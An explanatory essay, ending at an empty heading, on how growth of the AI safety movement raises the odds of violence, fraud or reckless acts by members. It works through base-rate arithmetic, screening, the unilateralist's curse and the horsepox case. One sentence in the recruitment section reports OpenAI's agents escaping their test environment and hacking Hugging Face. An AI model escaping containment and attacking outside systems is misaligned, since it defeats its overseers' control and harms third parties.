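# How a Growing AI Safety Community Can Limit Harmful Acts by Its Members

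## Why recruiting more people raises the chance of a harmful act

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, funders, campaigners and volunteers who work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Many members think that AI systems more capable than people could escape human control, and some think this could kill everyone. For most of its history, the community was small and recruited mostly from universities and technology companies. It now recruits far more widely, and some groups look for people who will risk their careers or their freedom for the cause.

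Growth brings money, skills and political influence. It also makes it more likely that someone in the community will commit assault, fraud or another seriously harmful act, even if the new members are no worse than the old ones. Nobody is in charge of the community as a whole, so nobody can decide who joins it.

### Who belongs to the community

AI safety overlaps with two older networks, effective altruism and the rationalist community. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and many of its people. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong, and its members care about better reasoning and have worried about advanced AI from the start. Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* distinguishes AI safety from effective altruism but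 calls them "deeply entangled", because many of the best-known people in AI safety speak at effective altruist conferences and share donors with the movement. Someone may belong to all three networks, or may hand out leaflets for an AI safety group without ever having read LessWrong.

No organisation decides who can join the AI safety community or who must leave it. A charity can dismiss an employee, and a conference host can turn someone away, but that person can still go to another group's meetings or start their own group. The community also has no membership list to check after a crime, whereas a university can look up whether a suspect taught or studied there. "Someone associated with the movement" can therefore mean either the director of a research institute or a stranger who posted a few times in a public chat.

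It is even harder to say where the community ends, because many people oppose AI for other reasons. In April 2026 an attacker fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician in protest at plans for data centres, according to a Guardian article republished by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. Opposition to data centres differs from fear of losing control of AI, and it would be a mistake to count that attack against the AI safety community without some further link. Mauro Lubrano, a scholar of anti-technology extremism, similarly said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that campaigners who want regulation or a pause are easy to confuse with groups that want to destroy technology by force, but clearly different from them.

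### How recruitment has widened

Until recently, the community worked mostly out of public view, talking directly to executives, researchers and officials. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls this the "inside game". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that wealthy donors funded this work with hundreds of millions of dollars in grants over the past decade, and that the grants created a supply of trained people for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the US government.

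The paid workforce is still small. About 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, roughly 300 of them on technical research and the rest on policy, advocacy and similar work. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, with roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. These estimates come from staff counts at known organisations. They leave out academics who do the same work under another label, and they rest partly on guesses about how many people at large institutes work on AI safety. Fellowships, the short training programmes through which most researchers enter the field, should train another 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants, but they select for research ability, which doesn't show whether a person is likely to cause harm.

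A campaign that seeks mass support cannot be as selective. PauseAI, a confederation of campaign groups in 17 countries, wants a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That week 681 people signed up, according to the Guardian article in Formosa Deportiva, more than had worked full time on technical AI safety the year before. Signing up takes very little effort, and some of those people will never come to a meeting.

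Attendance at street protests has also grown. A London march in early 2026 was the biggest protest against AI that the UK had seen, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, and it introduced Pull The Plug, a new group that favours disruptive direct action and had about 300 members by the autumn. PauseAI's British branch brought out roughly 1,000 people on 21 November, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), which reports on a further march two weeks later.

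Other groups are training people to reach audiences that marches could not. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme that finished in Berkeley in spring 2026, took about a dozen experienced online video makers, including former climate activists and a romance novel reviewer. It required that 60% of what they published during the programme deal with AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has funded 30 similar projects. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established YouTube creator got 1.6 million.

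Viewers of outreach videos are not members, but they can take the message seriously and act on it without ever meeting anyone in the community. Organisers then have no chance to talk to them, notice that something is wrong or ask them to leave. Video adds such people faster than any other outreach method.

### Four kinds of harm

"Serious harm" covers acts that have little in common, and a precaution against one of them may do nothing about another.

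One person can carry out an attack alone, even someone at the edge of the community with no job or friends in it. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about the risk of extinction from AI.

Fraud requires other people's trust and usually money, so the people who commit it tend to be central members of a community. For example, Sam Bankman-Fried, who owned the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of effective altruism's most celebrated donors when the exchange collapsed in 2022. Looking for danger among awkward newcomers would not have identified him.

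Abuse of other members includes sexual harassment, coercion and exploitation by people who control a job, a grant or a room in a shared house. Victims may keep quiet because the abuser is important to a cause they believe in. Small communities whose members live and work together are especially vulnerable, because someone who complains can lose both their home and their income.

The last kind of harmful act is the well-meant project that backfires. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained the dangers of advanced AI to a wide public. According to Transformer, the fears it spread were part of the motive for founding OpenAI, which then became one of the leaders of the race that much of the community wants to stop. It is debatable whether founding OpenAI did more harm than good, but checks on character would have found nothing in a case like this. The danger again comes partly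 from the number of people involved, because when many well-meaning people can each act alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to go ahead (the "unilateralist's curse"). Protest can also backfire. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI's global organisation, calls disruptive direct action "extremely counterproductive" because, he says, it lets AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

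### Why a movement wants risk-takers

Risk-takers are unusually willing to risk serious loss, to themselves or others, in the hope of a large gain. A movement that faces rich and fast-moving companies has good reasons to want such people. Founding an organisation means giving up a safer career for something that may well fail. Joseph Miller, for example, suspended his doctoral studies at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch. An employee who speaks out risks their salary and career, and Coxon's resignation did more for PauseAI's recruitment than the Hugging Face break-in did. Others have followed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because his team was working on chips to make AI much faster.

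Protest requires the same boldness. In August 2026 Wynd Kaufmyn went to jail for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, apparently the first person jailed for direct action against AI. Pho (2026) reports in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* that on 2 December Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices. Pho also notes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Most members, then, are cautious, which makes the bold ones more valuable to organisers.

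The definition covers losses to others as well as to oneself. Callender risked his own health, while Bankman-Fried risked his customers' deposits. A recruiter looking for nerve and independence may find it hard to tell a willingness to risk one's own losses from a willingness to risk other people's, since both kinds of person will ignore conventional advice and talk about how much there is to gain. It is unclear how often the same person has both. A belief that extinction is near probably makes the distinction harder to maintain, because almost any smaller loss can seem acceptable compared with the death of everyone.

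Effective altruists have argued over this since FTX. One view in the discussion under *Taking ethics seriously and enjoying the process*, a post on the movement's online forum, is that FTX's leaders did enormous damage and acted recklessly and unethically, but had an urgency and an ability to get things done that the rest of the movement badly lacks. The reply is that "heroic responsibility", the rationalist ideal of treating an outcome as entirely one's own responsibility whatever anyone else does, has a poor record even without FTX. People who adopt it predictably take on more than they can manage. The two positions are compatible, since a movement may need more people with drive and still get bad results from telling each of them that the world's survival depends on them personally.

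### The arithmetic of growth

A simple formula gives the effect of the number of members on the chance of a harmful act. The figures below are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose that each member has a chance *p* of doing serious harm in a given year, and let *p* be 1 in 10,000. The chance that a particular member does no such harm is then 1 − *p*, or 0.9999. For *n* members who act independently, the chance that all of them get through the year harmlessly is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever is left over is the chance of at least one harmful act:

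1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With 100 members this comes to about 1%. With 1,000 it is about 9.5%, and with 10,000 about 63%, even though no member has become more dangerous. Time has the same effect as headcount, so a community that stays at 1,000 members for ten years also has about a 63% chance of at least one such act.

In practice, some members are more dangerous than others. If 50 of the 1,000 members (5%) each have a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of committing a harmful act, ten times that of the others, the chance of a year without harm is 0.9999^950 × 0.999^50, or about 0.865. The chance of at least one harmful act therefore rises from 9.5% to about 13.5%, and those 50 people account for roughly a third of the expected harm. In a community of 10,000 with the same mixture, the yearly chance is about 77%. Campaigns that appeal especially to risk-takers are a worry because they may raise the average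 *p* as well as *n*.

By the same formula, a community that grows from 1,000 members to 10,000 can keep its yearly risk at 9.5% only if the average member becomes about one-tenth as likely to commit a harmful act. Some advocates of a broad movement think growth itself lowers that likelihood. Transformer points to the climate movement, which grew from a small group of worried scientists into a global cause without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising gives angry people a better option than violence. If that is right, *p* falls as *n* rises. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because few climate campaigners have told their followers that everyone may die within ten years.

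All of this assumes independence, meaning that one member's act doesn't affect whether another member acts. That assumption fails in at least three ways, some of which raise the chance of a harmful act while others lower it.

Members may act together. Suppose the 1,000 members belong to 100 closed groups of ten, and the members of each group either all do harm together or do none. If each group has the same yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of doing harm, the chance of an incident in a given year falls from 9.5% to about 1%, but each incident involves ten people.

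Members may also react to the same events. Suppose that *p* is zero in nine years out of ten and 1 in 1,000 in the tenth, when the news is frightening. The long-run average for each member is still 1 in 10,000. The chance of at least one act averages about 6.3% a year, which is lower than 9.5%, but all of the risk falls in the bad year, when the chance is 63%. Something similar may apply to AI safety, because volunteers arrived fastest during the alarming weeks of August and September 2026.

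Finally, one harmful act may inspire others. Imitation does not change the chance of a first act, but it makes later ones more likely. A community that has just had a violent incident should therefore consider another more likely than the first was.

### Why screening finds so few dangerous people

An obvious response is to screen people before giving them membership, a role, money or access. The base rate, meaning the proportion of dangerous people among those screened, makes screening difficult.

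Suppose one of 10,000 applicants is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. That would be an impressive test of human character, and it would probably catch the dangerous applicant. But it would also flag about 500 harmless people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 550 chance of being dangerous. For a flagged person to have an even chance of being dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 harmless people.

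The result depends heavily on the base rate. After FTX collapsed, some people in effective altruism argued for assuming that more than 1 member in 100 was able and ambitious but also reckless, deceptive or self-deluded enough to do a lot of damage. At exactly 1 in 100, the same test on 10,000 people flags 90 of the 100 dangerous people and 495 harmless ones. About 15% of the people flagged are therefore dangerous, which is a reason to look more closely at someone who is flagged but still a poor reason to condemn them.

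The harm done by a false alarm also matters, and it varies between organizations. A foundation with one post to fill and 200 good candidates loses little by passing over ten of them because of doubtful warning signs, and the caution is probably worth it when the post carries control of large sums. A volunteer movement that turned away 500 harmless people to stop one dangerous person would lose much more. It would insult many of its supporters, and it would tend to lose the unusual and strong-willed ones first, since a personality test would flag traits that make a good founder or whistleblower.

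Threats and assaults are better evidence of danger than odd opinions or an appetite for risk, because most people with those traits never hurt anyone, while very few harmless people threaten or assault someone. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that half of all dangerous people make a serious threat before they do something worse, and that 1 in 10,000 harmless people ever makes one. Among the same 10,000 applicants, screening for threats would miss the dangerous person half the time, so it is less sensitive than the personality test. But it would raise only about one false alarm, compared with 500 for the test, and a person who had made such a threat would have about a one in three chance of being dangerous.

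Excluding people for their conduct has other advantages. A threat or an assault is wrong in itself, so a group can exclude the person responsible without predicting what they will do next. The group can also announce the rule in advance and apply it equally to famous donors and newcomers. The accused can dispute the facts, which is hardly possible when the complaint is that they seem unstable.

The evidence is sometimes less clear. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, parted ways with John Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which Sherman told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the laboratories. Transformer reports that Sherman expressed regret for the wording and said he had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down. A violent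 figure of speech is much weaker evidence of danger than a threat against a named person. The Center could still act on it, because an employer may decide what its spokesman says in public. A loose network has no such power, and the warnings are often scattered across it. One group may see an outburst and another may hear of a threat, without either knowing what the other knows.

### Attracting a dangerous person and making one

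A movement can be linked to a harmful act in two ways. It may attract someone who was already dangerous and would have done comparable damage elsewhere, or it may make someone dangerous who would otherwise have been harmless, through its teachings, the company it provides or the despair it causes. Growth adds to the total harm if the movement makes people dangerous, but if it only attracts people who already were, growth mainly changes which movement the harm is linked to.

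A harmful act can seldom be attributed entirely to a person's disposition or entirely to a movement's ideas. The essay *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism* attributes much of Bankman-Fried's behaviour to personality, but also finds that effective altruist ideas about maximising expected value (the average of the possible results, weighted by how likely each one is) served as a catalyst. On this account, his disposition came first, and the ideas gave him a justification for acting on it and let him do so on a larger scale. A movement can also give someone who is already violent a new target, which puts that target at greater risk even if the number of violent people stays the same.

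The dispute became sharper after the attack on Altman's home. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the movement, told Fortune that apocalyptic talk about AI can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. *You can't trust violence*, an advocate's reply on LessWrong, rejects violence and calls it a double standard to blame people who warn of a danger for what others do about it. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Weiss-Blatt's is about causes and the reply is mainly about blame. A true warning may contribute to a crime without the person who gave it being at fault.

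Some people inside the community had worried about the causal question. *Death and desperation*, another LessWrong post, describes how people might come to believe that they and their families are under threat, run out of things to try, and begin to see an attack with little chance of success as their only hope. The post singles out those who are already lonely, anxious or depressed and who dream of saving humanity. This is a plausible account of how a movement could make someone dangerous, but it also describes people whom the same movement would attract.

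Counting cases will not settle the matter soon. The advocate who wrote the reply knew of no violent act in the name of AI safety before the one against Altman. If there had been exactly one such act in 10,000 member-years (for example, 1,000 members over ten years), the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate per member would run from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A rate at the low end would mean the community was remarkably peaceful, while a rate at the high end would be alarming. A fair comparison would also need the rate among outsiders of the same age and sex, because young men commit more violence than other people, whatever they believe.

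Whether people arrive dangerous or become dangerous after joining still matters for deciding what to do. A group can guard against people who arrive dangerous by checking references before it gives them money or authority, and by acting on threats. Neither measure would have revealed a problem with a recruit who was harmless when they joined and changed over the next two years. Only people who see the recruit every week are in a position to notice that change, and someone who has learned all they know about AI from videos may have no such people around them.

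## The unilateralist's curse and the proposal to defer to others

Well-meaning people can do serious harm when they misjudge what they are doing. If many of them could each take the same drastic step, one person's misjudgment is enough for it to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argued in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that anyone in this position should become less willing to act alone. Effective altruists turned the argument into practical advice about when to go ahead with a project.

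### When the curse arises

Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which each of the world's twenty most technologically advanced countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen consider the idea and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. None of the governments is selfish, but the one that disagrees with the rest decides the outcome for everyone.

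The curse arises under fairly strict conditions. Several people (or companies, or governments) must each be able to take the action whatever the others think. The action must have large effects on others, and its value must not depend on who carries it out. Each person wants to act only if this would serve the common good, but has to estimate the action's value and may be wrong. Since one willing person is enough, whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate. The average estimate of a large group may be very accurate, but the highest will usually be too high, and it tends to get further from the truth as the group grows.

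The idea comes from auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth. One historical example is from 1859, when Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting, reportedly expecting that they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A less clear case is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it in 1979 because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Probably only four governments knew the mechanism, and each had kept it secret. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

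### A worked example

Suppose an action's true value is −1, meaning it would make the world worse. Each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error, which follows a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so an ordinary misjudgment is roughly one unit. A person will think the action is good if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time.

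If *n* people judge independently, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^*n*. This is the formula for the general effect of growth, with the chance of a misjudgment in place of the chance of doing harm. It gives about 58% for five people and over 99.9% for fifty. The results for worse actions are as follows.

| True value of the action | 1 person | 5 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
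|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 68% | over 99.9% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.7% | 6.5% | 74% |

Hardly anyone makes an error three times the ordinary size, so a small group is fairly safe from terrible ideas, but a group of 1,000 probably includes someone who will make one that large. As the group grows, mildly harmful actions therefore become more frequent, and someone becomes more likely to sincerely mistake a very harmful action for a good one. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives one exception with its proof. If errors have a maximum size and the action is worse than that maximum, nobody will think it good, however large the group becomes.

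The strength of the curse depends on how many people could take a particular action, which may be far fewer than the number of members. Perhaps a dozen researchers could publish a dangerous result, but almost any member could disrupt a public event or make a reckless accusation online.

Even when each organisation usually judges well, the chance that at least one acts harmfully can be high. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that want to protect AI systems from mistreatment, gives the example of ten sincere organisations that each judge tricky cases correctly 90% of the time. If all ten considered the same harmful campaign separately, there would be about a 65% chance that at least one approved it.

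### Recruits who trust their own judgment

A newcomer to AI safety may notice a bold step that nobody has taken. If the step is obvious and the community is large, many people have probably considered it and decided against it, and their inaction is evidence that it is a bad idea. Newcomers can easily miss this evidence because people seldom announce what they have decided not to do.

Inexperience also makes errors larger. If a newcomer's typical error is twice that of other people, their chance of approving the −1 action rises from 16% to 31%. Someone who joined because they think most of the world is wrong about AI may also be used to going against general opinion, and may attribute other members' hesitation to timidity. Recruiters look for this independence of mind, but it is dangerous in people who can do something irreversible without help.

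### Talking, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people acting for the common good should become less likely to start or block something alone. The reduction should be just large enough that the group as a whole acts neither too often nor too rarely. They describe three ways to achieve this.

The simplest remedy is to talk before acting. People who share their evidence and reasoning may find that they agree, though even fully informed people sometimes still disagree. Talking takes time, and people have to know who else could act. It is especially difficult when the disputed action is releasing a secret, because explaining the problem to more people may give the secret away.

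People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone, just as a sensible bidder offers less than an item seems to be worth. They ask themselves how good the action would be if everyone else who could take it thought it was a mistake. Suppose that possible actions are good as often as bad, and that four people could take each one. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each person should then act only if their estimate is above 1, instead of above zero. The chance that at least one person takes an action worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while an action worth +1 still happens 94% of the time. People using this method have to guess how many others are in the same position, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could do the calculation for a real decision.

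The last approach is to let others decide while keeping one's own opinion, which the paper summarizes as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule would help, such as leaving the decision to the tallest person able to act. More realistically, people could defer to existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they can't hold one, imagine how it would go. American microbiologists made a collective decision of this kind in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference the next year at Asilomar, California, where participants broadly agreed on guidelines.

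The rules have very different effects. These figures are for five people with independent errors.

| Who decides | Chance that a −1 action happens | Chance that a +1 action happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One person, chosen arbitrarily | 16% | 84% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone may veto | 0.01% | 42% |

Majority voting works well, but somebody has to decide who may vote. If only people capable of the action can vote, the result may favour going ahead, because those who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the means. If everyone affected can vote, many voters may know too little. A country that will ignore a vote it loses has a weak claim to take part. In AI safety, the voters would also be hard to find.

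Voting also works less well when people make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, such as having read the same few authors. Shared errors weaken the curse, because a group of similar people is less likely to include someone who badly overestimates the action's value. The chance that someone takes the −1 action falls to 41% for five people and about 78% for fifty. But shared errors also make the vote less reliable. A majority of a very large group would almost never support the −1 action if errors were independent, but would support it about 8% of the time with shared errors.

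A comment on the LessWrong post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* describes a population in which 90% of people take their opinion on some topic from one guru. A vote would make that one person's opinion look like a broad consensus. AI safety may have a milder form of this problem, because many people in it learned the subject from the same websites and fellowships. The commenter recommends that people form their own views but consult a range of other people's before doing anything important. A community that pressures its members to agree would lose the independent opinions that make consulting them worthwhile.

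### The horsepox virus

In the best-known modern example, a team led by David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta, made horsepox virus in the laboratory in 2016. Horsepox does not cause disease in people and is probably extinct in nature, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Tonix, a New York drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that publishing the method would help someone make smallpox.

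Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether making the horsepox virus was a case of the unilateralist's curse. Lentzos (2018), in *How do we control dangerous biological research?*, quotes the core of the argument, which is that if 100 well-meaning scientists each consider the experiment separately, preventing it requires all 100 to decide against it. Lentzos blames American policy for leaving such decisions mainly to individual researchers, and notes that the policy would not have covered this experiment, which was privately funded.

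Talking first might well have changed the outcome. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), Evans learned in 2014 that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a natural sample of horsepox, which he says it would have supplied for research. Evans worried that some old restriction on the sample might later prevent Tonix from selling a vaccine. But Seth Lederman, the head of Tonix, told NPR he had not known about the sample and would not have wanted to make the virus if he had, though Evans thought they had discussed the sample.

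Evans also sat on the World Health Organization committee that oversees smallpox research. In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) complains that the committee heard about the experiment only after the team had finished.

The same problem arose with publication. Two leading journals turned the paper down before *PLOS One* accepted it, and Inglesby points out that one willing journal is enough. *PLOS One* asked a committee to weigh the security risks. Its half-dozen or so members discussed the paper by email for a couple of weeks without consulting outside security experts, and its chair was a poxvirus researcher who knew Evans well. A group made the decision, but its members may have shared blind spots.

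Whether Evans acted alone is open to dispute. Noyce and Evans (2018), in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, replied that they had told the World Health Organization about their research interests, obtained every institutional approval they needed and commissioned a legal review. They also had four Canadian federal agencies evaluate the paper, though the virus already existed by then.

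The case also doesn't fit the model perfectly. A new smallpox vaccine could have earned Tonix a transferable government voucher, potentially worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so the common good was not the only motive. Experts also disagree about how much the paper would help someone make smallpox. The case is good evidence that one team and one journal can decide a question that affects everyone, but nobody has shown that their decision was wrong.

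### From the model to practical advice

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists, applies this argument in its guide *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*. The guide recommends showing a project to informed people in the field and trying to agree with them about its value. If a significant minority still expects the project to do significant harm, it advises against going ahead. It gives much less weight to doubts about whether the project will achieve anything, because some people will always be unexcited by a new idea.

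That distinction makes a large difference. Suppose that two objectors out of five can stop a project. If anyone who gives the project a negative value counts as an objector, about 18% of projects worth +1 would be stopped. If only people who put the value at −1 or lower count, fewer than 1% would be stopped, but about 15% of projects worth −1 would go ahead, and no other threshold would prevent both kinds of mistake.

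80,000 Hours considers AI policy and strategy perhaps the riskiest area it recommends. Success is hard to measure, people dispute whether the problem is real, and progress depends on cooperation between groups with conflicting interests. Its guide generally advises working in a field for one to three years before leading a high-stakes project, and warns that if organisations grow too fast, they will see more unilateral action and errors of judgment.

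Two speakers at an effective altruism conference in London in 2018 gave similar advice. They recommended coordinating with others who had considered the same idea, and they preferred a majority vote because requiring unanimity would prevent too many good projects. One speaker admitted to asking for plenty of feedback in the past and then going ahead with the original plan anyway.

The main practical weakness of the advice, as 80,000 Hours concedes, is that cautious people, who need the warning least, will probably take it most seriously. In the model, if 45 people out of 50 always defer to the group and five never do, the chance that someone takes the −1 action is still 58%, the same as with the five alone. The chance is probably higher in practice, because people who ignore advice are likely to be overconfident in other ways. Some effective altruists say that the harmful projects they know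 of came from people who were seeking power or did not care what others thought, and that more advice would have done little to stop them.

A community has more influence over projects that need its help, because a founder who needs grants, staff or a venue must first persuade several other people. 80,000 Hours also recommends withdrawing cooperation from people who break shared norms, but someone who doesn't need that cooperation can go ahead anyway.

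### The bureaucrat's curse

If one objection is enough to stop a project, the most pessimistic person decides. Some effective altruists call this the "bureaucrat's curse". Bostrom and colleagues treat it as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, and their principle also applies to someone who could block a good project on their own. If five people each have a veto, an action worth +1 has a 58% chance of being blocked, the same as the chance that a −1 action goes ahead when any of the five may act alone. With fifty vetoes, the +1 action would almost never happen.

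A community can unintentionally give individual members a veto. A founder who asks ten people for comments may feel irresponsible going ahead if one objects strongly, even if the other nine approve. Critics inside effective altruism have complained that people also use the curse to argue against competition, as if a second organisation in a field needed the first one's permission. The loss is hard to see because nobody can observe the good that an abandoned organisation would have done.

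Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, adds that society often benefits when individuals are too optimistic. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because many later stages of testing can detect dangers. Most new businesses fail, but an economy does better if people keep starting them. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI fits all three categories. On this view, releasing a powerful AI system calls for far more deference than starting a local discussion group or publishing an unpopular opinion.

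### People who were right to act alone

Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those colleagues, he would have kept silent. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal and accept that universal conformity might have made history worse. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other examples of people who acted against the prevailing view, including Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman. It also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including the wish to fit in and the threat of prison.

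Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the lone actors who succeeded and forget those who failed. They add that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse moved them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, the principle is more useful where dissent is now easier. They also argue that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the American public. This last reply is a little too convenient, since anyone who is sure they are right can imagine an electorate that would agree.

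A better answer may be that Ellsberg's situation did not meet the conditions for the curse. A commenter on LessWrong points out that many of the people who kept the papers secret had taken part in what the papers revealed, so it is doubtful that they were judging only the common good. The same would be true of an employee who wanted to reveal a danger at an AI company, because colleagues who know about the danger may have salaries and shares to protect. Their silence would be weak evidence that silence was right. Before deferring to other people, it helps to consider what they would lose by agreeing.

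Even someone who is right may do better with allies. The LessWrong post lists Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who discovered in 1847 that handwashing saved patients' lives, as a beneficial unilateralist. 80,000 Hours uses him as a warning, because conflicts with colleagues helped get his discovery rejected, and thousands of patients died before others proved him right.

### Does the model cover deliberate violence?

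The model does not cover some serious harms, such as harassment, exploitation, and theft under cover of a good cause, because the people who commit them are not trying to estimate the common good. Bostrom and colleagues treat self-interest as a separate source of bad decisions.

However, an attack carried out for a cause can meet the conditions. The attacker needs nobody's permission, the act affects many other people, and the attacker may sincerely believe that it will save lives. Other members could carry out the same attack but reject the idea. In the model's terms, the attacker has made an extremely large error, and a community of 1,000 is more likely than a community of 50 to contain someone who makes one.

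The exact percentages mean little for errors of this size, because they depend on the far end of the bell curve, and nobody has measured whether real errors follow it. Someone who is desperate may also be biased towards drastic action. Bostrom and colleagues treat this bias as separate from the curse, since a badly biased person may go ahead even if nobody else could act.

These remedies are less suited to preventing violence. Someone planning an attack would risk arrest by asking informed people in the field for comments. They may consult only friends who already agree with them, and a majority of a small violent group may well vote for the attack.

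Treating an attack as wrong only because someone overestimated its benefits also raises a moral difficulty, since a more accurate estimate might justify the next one. Most people who reject murder do not think its wrongness depends on a calculation. Deferring to existing law avoids this problem, because the law already forbids violence and a person who obeys it does not need to estimate an attack's benefits. Bostrom and colleagues note that people with quite different moral theories could accept rules of this kind. A ban on violence is also much narrower than a general duty to conform, and it would not have stopped Ellsberg.

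## How effective altruism tried to control its growth and conduct

Advice to consult other people before acting works only if the person listens, or if someone can penalize them for ignoring it. Effective altruism has tried for years to gain that kind of influence over people who never formally joined it. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that runs the movement's main conferences and supports local groups, is the nearest thing it has to a headquarters. Because the Centre's staff and their critics have argued in public about how fast to grow, what to expect of people and how to deal with those who misbehave, this is the best-documented attempt to steer a movement that has no formal membership.

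### The case for growing slowly

Some of the Centre's caution came from a concern with fidelity, meaning how accurately people pass on an idea. Effective altruists call a cause "high impact" when strong evidence or arguments support it, the problem is large, few others are working on it and a solution looks possible. The Centre worried that after many retellings the phrase might mean only that there was some evidence and something to try. It was unsure how serious this danger was, but thought that simplified messages would make it much worse. *Movement Collapse Scenarios*, by rebecca_baron (2019), a post on the movement's online forum, quotes the argument and calls the resulting failure "dilution", in which so many newcomers misapply the ideas that the movement's name stops meaning anything.

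Small losses in each retelling add up quickly. As an illustration, if each retelling preserved 90% of an idea, 59% would remain after five retellings, but at 70% only 17% would remain. The qualifications probably disappear first because they are the least interesting part. Someone who learns from a short video that AI may kill everyone, but not why campaigners reject violence, has received a low-fidelity version of the message.

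The post recommends long texts and individual conversations, with growth slow enough for each newcomer to absorb the ideas before spreading them. A movement that doubles in a year has one experienced member for every newcomer, and one that triples has one for every two newcomers. Some dilution of the ideas might still be worth accepting. For global poverty or animal welfare, rebecca_baron thinks slightly better decisions across a large part of society could do more than a small group with exact ideas. According to the post, this is very unlikely for risks of human extinction, where success may depend on the quality of a few people's thinking.

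Early recruits also influence who joins later, because they write the introductory material, run the first groups and invite people like themselves. Effective altruism grew partly out of an internet forum about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall. In the movement's 2019 survey, about 70% of respondents identified with that theory. A movement devoted to doing the most good would attract utilitarians anyway, so the first members may not have caused the pattern. Still, a campaign whose first hundred volunteers enjoy confrontation could struggle to recruit patient people later.

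The Centre has also argued for extra caution over decisions that are hard to reverse. A small movement can expand later, but one that has become famous for a crude version of its ideas cannot make the public forget that version. Suppose a mass campaign has an 80% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 20% chance of doing 10 units of permanent harm. Launching it now is worth 6 units on average. If a year's trial would reveal which result to expect, but the delay would reduce the benefit to 8 units, waiting is worth slightly more, 6.4 units on average, because the movement could cancel a harmful campaign.

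### The case for growing faster

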